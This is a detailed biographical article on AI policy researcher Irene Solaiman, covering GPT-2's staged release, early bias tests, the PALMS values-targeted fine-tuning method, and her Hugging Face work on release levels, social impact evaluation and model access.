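# Irene Solaiman: her career and work from OpenAI to Hugging Face

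## From human rights work to OpenAI and the release of GPT-2 (to 2019)

Irene Solaiman is an American researcher who works on AI policy and how AI systems affect people. She joined OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later built ChatGPT, in 2019, and then spent a little under a year working on AI policy at the property company Zillow. In April 2022 she became head of global policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, and she has been its chief policy officer since 2025. She is listed first on the report in which OpenAI explained how it had released its GPT-2 model, and much of her later work is also about who should get access to a new model, and when.

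GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write. The numbers it learns in training are called parameters, or weights, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves.

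### From Maryland to Harvard

Solaiman took her first degree in international relations, not computing, at the University of Maryland, through a programme for which students write their own proposal. Her student profile, University of Maryland's *Irene Solaiman*, lists internships at the US embassy in Dar es Salaam and in two State Department bureaus. She was also a peer counsellor on a campus help hotline, and during a year abroad she volunteered at a Singapore shelter for abused domestic workers. In April 2017, in her final year, she accepted a State Department scholarship to study Bangla in Kolkata that summer, according to University of Maryland's *2017 Umd Critical Language Scholarship Recipients* (2017).

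Solaiman has described her work before AI as human rights policy and crisis intervention. In the Women in AI Ethics interview *#IamthefutureofAI*, she called those roles meaningful but "not sustainable for my mental health", and said she went to graduate school to find another way to have as much effect on people's well-being. There she learned to code and came across generative modelling (building systems that produce text or images), which seemed to her full of unanswered questions. In Siili's podcast *Turing Test Ep. 1*, she said more bluntly that reading about human rights violations all day had been bad for her, and that code offered a way to strengthen people's rights instead of only reacting to violations. She gave both accounts years later, when she already had a career in AI, but they agree with each other, and records from the time mention the hotline and the shelter. She was at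 Harvard by the fall of 2018, so most of the work she describes must date from her student years and the short gap after them.

Solaiman earned a Master in Public Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. She also joined the first cohort of a student fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which started in the fall of 2018 as "Techtopia". Harvard University's *Harvard students explore ethics in tech* describes seventeen students from nine schools who spent the spring of 2019 on joint projects, including a browser plug-in about privacy and a guide to help local governments buy automated decision-making technology responsibly. Solaiman's subjects in the fellowship were privacy and the ethics and governance of AI.

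Her mix of training shaped how she approached the job that followed. She told Women in AI Ethics that she got used to being the only person in the room with a social scientist's view, and that understanding the particular system she was dealing with helped most. She thinks a social scientist in the field doesn't strictly need a computer science degree, but calls one "immensely helpful".

### GPT-2, and who decided to hold it back

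OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects common in that text, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes made physical errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

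OpenAI's decision not to publish the full GPT-2 model caused the stir. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other groups could rebuild the model, but that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion.

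Solaiman was still a student at Harvard when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Seven people signed the announcement, including Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and the model's lead developer, Alec Radford. Eight signed a May update, in which OpenAI first set out the idea of releasing the model in stages. Solaiman signed neither, but she is the first author of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report that OpenAI published in August with the third version of the model and expanded in November. The OECD's *Irene Solaiman*, a biography from her OpenAI years, places the Harvard fellowship before her job at OpenAI. She therefore most likely joined between late spring and August 2019, though these biographies do not give a month.

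That timing matters for a claim that profiles of her now repeat. In *Irene Solaiman* (2023), an entry in its list of young innovators for that year, MIT Technology Review wrote that she "led a new approach" to the release of GPT-2 and recommended releasing models in phases. She did recommend phased release in print. But if "led" means that she came up with staged release or ran it from the start, the dates count against the claim. OpenAI had withheld the model in February, named and defined the method in May, and published two of the four versions before her name appeared in any published credits. She may have helped earlier without being credited, but nothing in those credits suggests it.

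The report on GPT-2's staged release lists its authors in descending order of contribution, and Solaiman comes first, ahead of people who had been involved for months. Brundage, listed second, had earlier led a well-known paper on the malicious use of AI. Clark was OpenAI's policy director, and Amanda Askell, listed fourth, had co-signed the May update. So Solaiman contributed more than anyone else to the analysis of the staged release and the written case for doing it again, within months of leaving a master's programme. The press did not single her out at the time. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) credited the report to "the policy team" and quoted Clark.

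### The four steps

OpenAI released the first version in February, with 124 million parameters, about 8% as many as the full model. It originally gave the figure as 117 million and later corrected it, so both figures appear in print. At the time of the release, OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest, but it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

In May, OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters and said it would publish the models from small to large, leaving time after each release for people to examine the new model and see how others used it. Selected outside researchers would get the two largest versions early. OpenAI said it was releasing the 355-million-parameter model because coherent text was harder to get from it than from the full model, many groups could already train something similar, and people wanted it for good purposes. The company also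 published a large set of text samples from all four sizes so that researchers could work on detecting GPT-2's writing without having the biggest models.

The version with 774 million parameters followed in August, together with the first edition of the report and a template legal agreement for organisations that want to share models privately. By then OpenAI had four research partners at work:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation that a language model has written.
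- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at what extremists could do with GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon built probes for bias in the model.
- The University of Texas at Austin tested whether GPT-2's text remains detectable after someone has fine-tuned the model on specialised material.

OpenAI could still have cancelled the last step if a partner had reported a bad finding or people had abused the 774 million parameter version. Neither led it to do so, and in November the company released the full 1.5 billion parameter model with its weights and code. Other organisations had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it continued with its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release, a different aim from keeping a dangerous tool out of circulation.

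### What the pauses turned up

To judge the risk, Solaiman and her co-authors sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier is people with little of either, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier is people who can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam bot. The top tier is skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, especially state-backed ones. OpenAI watched online forums for signs of the lower two tiers. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly with a weak grasp of machine learning, but hardly anyone doing it. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no code, instructions or actual cases.

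This is decent evidence about amateurs but almost none about the most capable actors, because a competent intelligence service does not discuss its plans on a public forum. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that a determined group could build its own copy of the model without waiting for a release.

For the Cornell research, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people fake news stories written by GPT-2 and asked whether they found them credible. A person had picked the samples by hand, because a real disinformation operation would do the same. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and stories from either of the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time. In one group of readers that OpenAI cited in August, 72% found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.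 Because the samples were hand-picked, these figures describe what a person could produce with the model and are a poor guide to its average output.

A follow-up study removed the human selector and had readers score text from each size of model out of ten. The 355 million version got 6.07, the 774 million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In August, OpenAI had become more cautious about release because the fake text came so close to the real text. In November, the small gap between the two largest models made it "more inclined" to publish the full one. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the second is only about what a release adds to the models already out. The larger increase in score, 0.65 points against 0.19, was between the 355 million and 774 million versions, and OpenAI had already released the 774 million version in August.

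Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models could write synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that GPT-2 could be misused, whether or not anyone had done so yet.

OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from the human-selected web pages on which GPT-2 had trained. It caught about 95% of the text from the largest model, which the company judged too low for the detector to work alone. If one post in a hundred on a website came from a machine, and the detector caught 95% of those but also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 by machines and 495 by people. About five in six flags would be wrong. In August, OpenAI had said a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.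 Fine-tuning GPT-2 lowered the detection rate further, and text from larger models was harder to classify. OpenAI therefore wanted detectors to be used alongside human judgment and metadata, meaning information about where a text came from and who posted it. It published the detector even though it knew this would help people who wanted to evade it.

The report also covered tests for bias in GPT-2, the subject Solaiman pursued next at OpenAI. She and her co-authors recommended that the field develop better ways to weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks, and channels for laboratories to talk to each other before they publish.

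### The case against withholding

Many machine learning researchers disliked the February decision from the start. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled at the end of that year that these researchers saw it as a bid for publicity and objected that nobody could check the results without access to the model. People in AI policy were mostly pleased, even those who did not think GPT-2 especially risky, because somebody had finally begun to work on norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

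The most careful argument for release came within a day from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he estimated the cost of copying the model. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 was ten times the size, so he assumed eighty processors for a month, which would cost about $50,000 to rent, and doubled that to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Buying hardware instead would cost around $20,000 but take ten months. Howard thought it worthwhile that withholding the model would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, since computer security researchers who find a flaw are expected to warn people before publishing the details. But a government trying to swing an election could easily afford $100,000, while a small research group would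 struggle to. Withholding the model would therefore keep it from people who might build defences and barely hinder the most dangerous attackers. Howard ended undecided and wrote that both choices sounded bad to him.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, sided with OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He worried that the model could be used for astroturfing, or faking popular support, which would take only thousands of short, varied comments, not long coherent articles. He accepted much of what Howard had said, including that a copy would probably be online within a few months and that large companies and governments could pay for their own. But he saw withholding the model as practice, because he thought it was better for the field to argue about publication over a model with limited stakes than over a later one with high stakes.

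As predicted, others copied GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, although none had yet released a full-size model. That month MIT Technology Review quoted Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University who had recreated an open-source version. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools available for detecting their own text. OpenAI's detector partly supports his argument, since training on the largest model's output made it more accurate. But OpenAI had published samples of that output in May, and researchers could study those without the weights.

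By contrast, Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, decided against release. According to CSET, he had announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in open defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. A norm is weak, however, if it depends on persuading each replicator in turn. In August OpenAI called coordination between laboratories difficult but possible, and said it was often unclear whom to approach in another organisation about an unreleased model. Solaiman and her co-authors defended the use of the time, arguing that staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating and that the partners had measured risks that were guesswork in February.

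The critics had the stronger case about GPT-2 itself. The secret lasted about six months, and OpenAI had no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model. The precedent set by the staged release is harder to dismiss. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had not been very useful for a model so easy to copy, but that people would now see it as an option for future projects. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the "fanfare" around GPT-2, though his own institute had adopted a staged release for its text generator Grover. Hugging Face, Solaiman's future employer, was one of the first organisations to follow OpenAI's example. In May 2019 it published a conversational demo based on GPT-2 and chose not to release the large version. The history was still disputed in March 2025, when Brundage, who had left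 OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the story of the GPT-2 release in a new post, as Fortune (2025) reported.

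## Bias research and fine-tuning GPT-3 towards chosen values (2019 to 2022)

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, Solaiman and her co-authors tested the model for social bias. They put the results in an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) and called them preliminary. In 2021, she and a colleague, Christy Dennison, published a method for steering GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, towards values that its developers choose.

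### Bias tests in English and Bangla

The team gave GPT-2 the start of a sentence, collected at least 100 continuations and read them to see what kind of person each described. GPT-2 mostly described criminals as male. It described victims as male slightly more often than female, but male victims tended to be shot, beaten or stabbed, while female victims tended to suffer sexual misconduct and domestic abuse. It usually described police suspects as either white or black, and it associated the word "God" with Christianity. The two largest versions of GPT-2 did not differ significantly on gender, race or religion.

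These tests found associations but had no baseline for how an unbiased model would write. The team counted describing a suspect as either "white" or "black" as bias, and compared the output with US crime figures, in which men made up 73% of arrests in 2017. A model could match those figures and still treat people unfairly. Solaiman and her co-authors acknowledged that the field had no standard way to analyse bias and "no unbiased researchers", and that a different word, such as "lawbreaker", might change the result about suspects.

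The team also prompted GPT-2 in Bangla with the sentence "Every day I eat two bananas". The 774 million parameter version produced either Bangla characters that formed no words or unrelated English. One output looked like an academic citation about men, women and incumbency. The full model produced Bangla and related languages more often, though still mostly as gibberish. The team took this as a sign that larger models could improve in such languages, but one prompt is weak evidence for that. GPT-2 did poorly in Bangla because OpenAI had removed documents that were less than half English from the training data.

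The Bangla test in the GPT-2 report was probably Solaiman's, since she had accepted a scholarship to study the language in 2017, but the report does not credit it to any one author. GPT-3 did a little better. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) asked it how to translate "I love you" into Bangla, and it wrote Bangla words that meant roughly "I am my best gender your and my understanding". Their fine-tuned version gave the correct phrase, though in Latin letters, and then misplaced a word in a longer one. They picked both replies from ten attempts, so the examples don't show how often either model would answer this way.

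### Was she the first?

Some profiles of Solaiman credit her as the first person to test large language models for social bias. The biography that Women in AI Ethics published with her interview makes the narrower claim that she "initiated and led" research on bias and social impact at OpenAI.

The broader claim depends on the order of two publications a few weeks apart in 2019, and on what counts as a test. The GPT-2 bias appendix cites web sources accessed on 15 and 19 August, so the tests on the 774 million parameter version were probably in the report's first edition that month. In September, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) published *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, which they described as the first systematic study of bias in open-ended text generation. GPT-2 was one of the two models they tested. Their study must have taken longer than the gap between the two publications, so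 the work very likely overlapped.

The study by Sheng and colleagues was also the more rigorous of the two. They wrote ten sentence openings, such as "XYZ worked as", and replaced XYZ with each of six groups: women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people. They defined a measure called regard, which is how a text makes a reader think of the group it describes. Ordinary sentiment scores miss this. Two popular programs, for example, rated a sentence about someone working as a pimp as neutral. Three people labelled each of 360 samples with the group's name hidden, and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels. They used it to score 500 texts for each group in each of two contexts, jobs and respect. GPT-2 gave Black and gay people more negative associations in both contexts. It described women more negatively than men in sentences about jobs, but the reverse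 was true in sentences about respect.

The University of Oregon's work does not settle who was first, because OpenAI described the Oregon bias probes as still in development in the November edition of the GPT-2 report and gave no results from them. Researchers had also been finding human-like bias in simpler language software for years, and the report cited a well-known 2017 paper on it.

The evidence suggests that Solaiman was among the first people to test a large language model for social bias. She may well have been the first to publish such tests on the larger versions of GPT-2, but she had access to them before most outsiders did. Her OpenAI colleagues Sandhini Agarwal and Melanie Subbiah built the word-association tests for GPT-3, which Solaiman later reused, and she is not an author of the 2020 paper that introduced that model.

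### How PALMS works

GPT-3's largest version has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it through an API, a service that lets customers use a model without having its weights. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison developed their process while working on a use case for an API customer who needed the model to be respectful. The paper credits them equally.

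The process, PALMS for short, fine-tunes a trained model on a values-targeted dataset, a small set of written answers that show the desired behaviour. The question "What makes a person beautiful?" illustrates how its seven steps fit together.

1. Choose sensitive topics. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight categories, including terrorism, health and relationships. The beauty question belongs to "human characteristics and behavior".
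2. Describe the desired behaviour. In this category, they wanted the model to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty or likeability and to treat both as subjective.
3. Write prompts. They wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects (one asks why San Francisco doesn't build more housing) and 10 aimed at categories in which the model had done badly. The beauty question is one of the 10.
4. Write answers. They outlined the point that beauty depends on the beholder, and a professional writer turned the outline into a paragraph. It explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations, and that some people care most about faces, others about personality or body shape.
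5. Fine-tune the model. GPT-3 went through the 80 questions and answers twice.
6. Evaluate it on new questions. Asked "Who is the most beautiful person?", the original model described an old man with grandchildren and no wife, near the end of his life but still "healthy, wealthy and wise". The fine-tuned model answered that it depends on whom you ask.
7. Repeat. Where the results are weak, go back to the behaviour descriptions, the prompts or the answers.

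They repeated this process once. They probably added the beauty question in the second pass, since they had originally planned for 70 samples. In trial runs on the largest model, measures such as punctuation and answer length had levelled off at about 60 samples.

The quality of the writing mattered a lot. In an earlier attempt, one of the two researchers wrote the answers herself, and the model's output was no better than her samples and tended to be more biased, so they hired a writer. The final dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of the 570 gigabytes of text originally used to train GPT-3.

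### What changed in the models

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared each values-targeted model with the original (base) model and with a control model fine-tuned in the same way on 100 neutral snippets of good prose, about subjects such as astronomy and interest rates. They wrote 40 questions, five in each category, and took three answers to each from every model. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the desired behaviour, without knowing which model had produced it.

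The values-targeted models beat both the base and control models on these ratings, and the advantage grew with model size. For the largest model, the average ratings were:

| Category | Base model | Values-targeted model |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
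| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The beauty category improved most, possibly in part because at least two of the ten targeted training questions were about beauty and likeability, and one of them was close to a test question about getting classmates to like you. But 34 of the 40 test questions had nothing similar in the training set, so the model had learned something more general than ten stock answers. The gain on terrorism was small and was measured on only fifteen answers from each model.

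An answer with a better rating could still be unsafe. In one test question, a child described sexual abuse by a teacher. The base model generated a story that excused the teacher. The fine-tuned model's answer described the abuse as grooming and included a suggestion to tell the police or another adult, but it also included advice to be grateful for having a choice. Solaiman and Dennison called that advice actively harmful.

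Toxicity scores from Perspective, an automatic tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, agreed with the ratings. The largest base model scored worst and the largest values-targeted model best, with the control in between. The paper acknowledges that Perspective can flag a text merely for mentioning an identity and is more likely to mark African American English as toxic.

The word counts are weaker evidence, because a single top word is too erratic to show much about bias. For each gender, religion and racial group, Solaiman and Dennison generated 800 texts per prompt and recorded the most common descriptive word. In the largest model, the top word for White people changed from "Supremacist" to "Canadians", and the one for Muslims from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which they described as a new bias. Two of the smaller values-targeted models still produced "Isil"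 and "Terrorism" for Muslims. They also describe the base models' words for Black people as derogatory at every size, but their results don't support this. "Monster" and "Thug" were each the top word at one size, while the largest model's was "Combed".

Fine-tuning only slightly reduced the largest model's general ability. Its score moved by less than one percentage point on 11 of 18 tests, including some of the arithmetic tests and a word puzzle (the paper's summary gives the number as 12). The biggest loss was about two points, on adding six-digit numbers. Solaiman and Dennison skipped some standard language tests for lack of time.

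A more important weakness of the control is that its snippets were news and encyclopedia text, while the values-targeted data and all the test questions were in question-and-answer form. Some of the values-targeted models' advantage over the control could come from practice at answering questions, regardless of the values in the answers. Solaiman and Dennison suggested a control with the opposite values, which would have better isolated the effect of the values. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because OpenAI kept the 70 broad questions and their answers private under its data policy.

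Connor Leahy of the open-source research group EleutherAI, who had earlier decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, was impressed by how much such a simple method and small dataset could do. But in VentureBeat's *OpenAI claims to have mitigated bias and toxicity in GPT-3*, he pointed out that the method seemed to work only in models above about 6 billion parameters, which nobody outside OpenAI could get. He thought this showed why researchers need access to large models. In a post that ForkLog reproduced, OpenAI announced that it was already building the method into its safety work.

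Solaiman and Dennison's PALMS paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in December 2021. The conference accepted 2,344 of 9,122 submissions that year and made 3% spotlights, according to Synced (2021). Solaiman's biography lists the paper as a spotlight. The conference's page for it lists it as a poster and doesn't mention a spotlight, but that doesn't rule one out.

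### Whose values?

The ratings measure how closely a model follows positions that two people at OpenAI wrote down. They based those positions on US and international human rights law and on Western movements such as the US civil rights movement. The raters, 74% of whom were White, used a guide to the same positions. If those positions are parochial, a higher score means only that the model expresses parochial views more consistently.

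Solaiman and Dennison raised much of this themselves. They wrote that the power to set universally appropriate behaviour "cannot rest in any one entity", and explained that they had used the American perspective because it was the one they felt able to model. They offered their positions as a template that other groups could replace with their own. They also noted that the fine-tuned model could be imposing a Western idea of marriage when it advised someone to propose once both partners felt ready.

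Fine-tuning on 80 answers probably works by drawing out material that the model has already absorbed, and the paper concedes that it may struggle with cultures that are rare in the training data, which are the ones that most need a template. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* that over 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, and found cases in which the model shifted the values in a text from another country towards dominant American opinion. They praised work that aligns models with a fixed set of values, such as Google's use of human rights charters, but argued that models should also represent conflicting values.

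The other problem is who decides which positions a model is trained towards. Solaiman and Dennison thought that nearly any position could in theory be trained in this way, which makes the method as useful to a censor as to a minority community. They left open who should be consulted and who is accountable for harm. A catalogue of evaluations on Hugging Face includes a related caution about PALMS, that someone has to define what adherence to a culture means before people can rate it.

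By 2025, work on adapting models to particular cultures used far more data and more local expertise. A researcher at Microsoft Research describes a dataset of about 8 million synthetic examples in 13 Indian languages, made for further training of existing models. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a test of how well models handle Indian languages and culture, for which experts with native-level command of each language wrote both the questions and the marking criteria.

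### Zillow

Solaiman left OpenAI around the time PALMS came out. The paper's first version, from June 2021, lists both Solaiman and her co-author Dennison at OpenAI. The published version lists Solaiman at Zillow Group and Dennison at MIT, with a note that they did the work at OpenAI. Solaiman stayed at Zillow for nearly a year.

Her Women in AI Ethics biography says she "built AI policy at Zillow Group" but doesn't name a specific policy, product or result.

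## Research at Hugging Face on release, access and social impact (2022 to 2026)

Hugging Face (2026) reported that its hosting site grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. Release is a practical question for the company because it stores and distributes other people's models and can open a download to everyone, limit it to approved users or take it down.

Solaiman wrote about AI release in 2023 and again in 2025. In between, she helped lead a large group project on how to measure AI systems' effects on people.

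### Six levels of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which Solaiman wrote alone, sets out six levels of access to an AI system. It places systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on this scale, the release gradient, according to how their developers first released them.

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not even know it exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen but kept it fully closed.
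2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
3. Hosted: the developer runs the model on its own servers, and people use it through a simple interface. Midjourney's image generator works this way, through a website or the chat service Discord.
4. Cloud or API: customers connect their own software to the model, and the developer can track use. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 like this.
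5. Downloadable: people can get the weights, but the developer holds back other components, such as the training data. Her example is Meta's language model OPT-175B.
6. Fully open: anyone can download everything, including the training data and code. BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, released its multilingual model BLOOM this way.

Staged release is hard to place on this scale because the level of access changes over time. GPT-2, as Solaiman points out, ended up downloadable. A developer can also lose control of the process. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Developers separately choose who gets access, and can limit hosted, API or downloadable access to selected people. This works least well for downloads, because an approved user can share the files.

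The main trade-off is between spreading power and limiting risk. Only a few companies have the data, computing power and customers to build the largest systems. If they keep those systems closed, they decide what anyone else can study, and these mostly Western companies impose their values on users everywhere. Openness lets outsiders audit a system and build on it, but a developer can't easily see what people do with downloaded weights, and users can remove the content filters. People can also attack a closed model just by sending it queries. Solaiman doesn't recommend a level of openness or give a rule for weighing one harm against another, so two developers could use her scale to defend opposite decisions.

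Solaiman plotted the systems over time and found that restricted access to language models had become more common since GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while larger ones tended to be closed, especially those from big companies. Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems, while OpenAI usually offered restricted access. Her list was not exhaustive. She said it was unclear whether open projects would put pressure on closed companies.

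In a post that Solaiman co-wrote, Hugging Face reported that the Chinese company Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that OpenAI and Google now offer some open models. The post doesn't show that open projects caused these changes, and Hugging Face has an interest in that explanation.

Most of the technical safeguards that Solaiman lists work best when the developer controls access to the model. Rate limits cap how much a person can generate, filters block certain requests, and fixed replies handle the riskiest ones. She also lists watermarks in the output, detectors for machine-made content, encryption of the weights, and further training, including her own PALMS method. Other safeguards are social or legal: documentation, rewards for finding flaws, codes of conduct, and licences that forbid particular uses. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion both came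 with such a licence, but a developer can hardly enforce one on a model that runs on someone else's computer. The safeguards therefore become weaker as a release becomes more open, even though the developer needs them most for open releases.

Wide access can also reveal problems quickly. Meta withdrew the public demo of its Galactica language model within three days because people pointed out risks such as disinformation. Solaiman wanted simpler interfaces so that experts outside computer science could do this kind of testing. She also wanted public funding for researchers who couldn't afford the computing power.

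### Measuring social impact

Developers have to measure these risks before they can weigh them, and no standard existed for doing so. Solaiman and colleagues proposed a framework in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). She and Zeerak Talat, then at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, led the work and contributed equally. They began with two workshops for thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, and later brought in thirty more researchers at a conference.

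The paper had 18 authors in its first version and 31 in an expanded version for an Oxford University Press handbook. Solaiman's co-authors included Yacine Jernite, Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni, all at Hugging Face, and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. Luccioni contributed to the parts on the environment and Newman to those on trust and privacy. Solaiman is listed as a contributor to nearly every part, and is the only contributor listed for the part on widening gaps in resources.

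The framework separates what a team can test in a system before anyone has decided what to use it for from what it can only study once people are using the system. The first group has seven categories:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs and carbon emissions
- privacy and data protection
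- financial costs
- the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content

The second group, people and society, has five categories: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

Environmental impact shows how the two groups connect. For the system itself, a developer can record the hardware, running time and energy used in training, then estimate carbon emissions from the energy use with a tool such as CodeCarbon. But researchers disagree about what to include in the total. Manufacturing the chips also has a footprint, and data centres often disclose too little for anyone to calculate their share.

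Mining, water use and emissions harm poorer countries most, but neither a perfect figure for a system's environmental impact nor model testing would show this. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that developers track indirect emissions across a system's whole life, and that leaderboards rank models by energy efficiency.

The framework revisits a problem with cultural values that Solaiman had met in PALMS. Many tests treat a country as if it had one culture, so they mostly capture the views of its dominant group. She and her co-authors conclude that no system can be neutral and that evaluators should state whose values they are testing for.

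The framework is a guide to existing tests and their gaps, and it sets no pass marks. Evaluators are meant to give all the categories equal importance, which doesn't help a developer who has to trade one off against another. Because the framework focuses on measurable harms, a developer could not use it alone to decide whether a release would do more good than harm.

Researchers have since used the seven categories to check what developers publish. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. A score of 0 meant a report didn't mention the category, and 3 meant it gave enough detail to understand the result. Solaiman advised on the study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

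Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Some of that gap probably comes from the method. The team found outside studies by searching for each category, so those studies were almost certain to cover it, while a developer's report got a zero for every category it left out. The changes over time are more informative. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the earlier figure covers only four models. Bias reporting also declined but recovered in the last quarter of the study. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour.

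In interviews, one developer told the team that the environment had become "a touchy subject", and another said that the political climate led companies to downplay bias. Hugging Face also scored low, averaging 0.43, behind OpenAI at 0.74 and Google at 1.30. The scores measure how much detail a developer gives, not the quality of the tests.

The study came from the EvalEval Coalition, a research group that grew out of the 2023 framework. Hugging Face hosts the coalition with the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. Its largest recent project, described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), is a tool that combines scattered test results of all kinds into one record and shows what is missing. Solaiman is among the paper's senior authors. The team applied the tool to about 100,000 results for 5,816 models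 and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cover only public reporting. Developers may have better records in private, but buyers and regulators can't rely on those.

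### Access beyond release

Solaiman had noted in 2023 that many people who can download a large model can't run it. Two years later, she made this her main argument. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguished between a model that is available and one that is accessible. Release makes a model available, but three further things decide whether people can use it:

- Resourcing is whether they can afford to store, run and adapt it.
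- Technical usability is whether they have the skills and tools to work it, such as a chat window or an API, and whether the licence and the rules of their country let them.
- Utility is whether it does something they need, for instance in their language or with images.

Her co-authors were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Ariel Herbert-Voss of RunSybil, Jernite of Hugging Face, Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI and Andrew Trask of OpenMined. According to a note, being an author does not mean endorsing everything in the paper, so co-authorship is weak evidence that these people agree about openness.

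Almost everything that makes a model easier to use also helps people with bad intentions. A high price keeps out both spammers and researchers with little money. Support for a less common language serves its speakers, but few people may be able to monitor misuse in it. In her May 2025 talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) gave the example of the man who consulted ChatGPT before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck on New Year's Day. ChatGPT's weights were closed, but people without technical skills could easily use it through its text box.

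The paper compares two open-weight and two closed-weight models that topped a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025. Prices are per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Chips needed to run it | 12, about $300,000 | 8, about $256,000 | Developer supplies them | Developer supplies them |
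| API price for output | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Languages listed | 8 | Over 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Users can fine-tune it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

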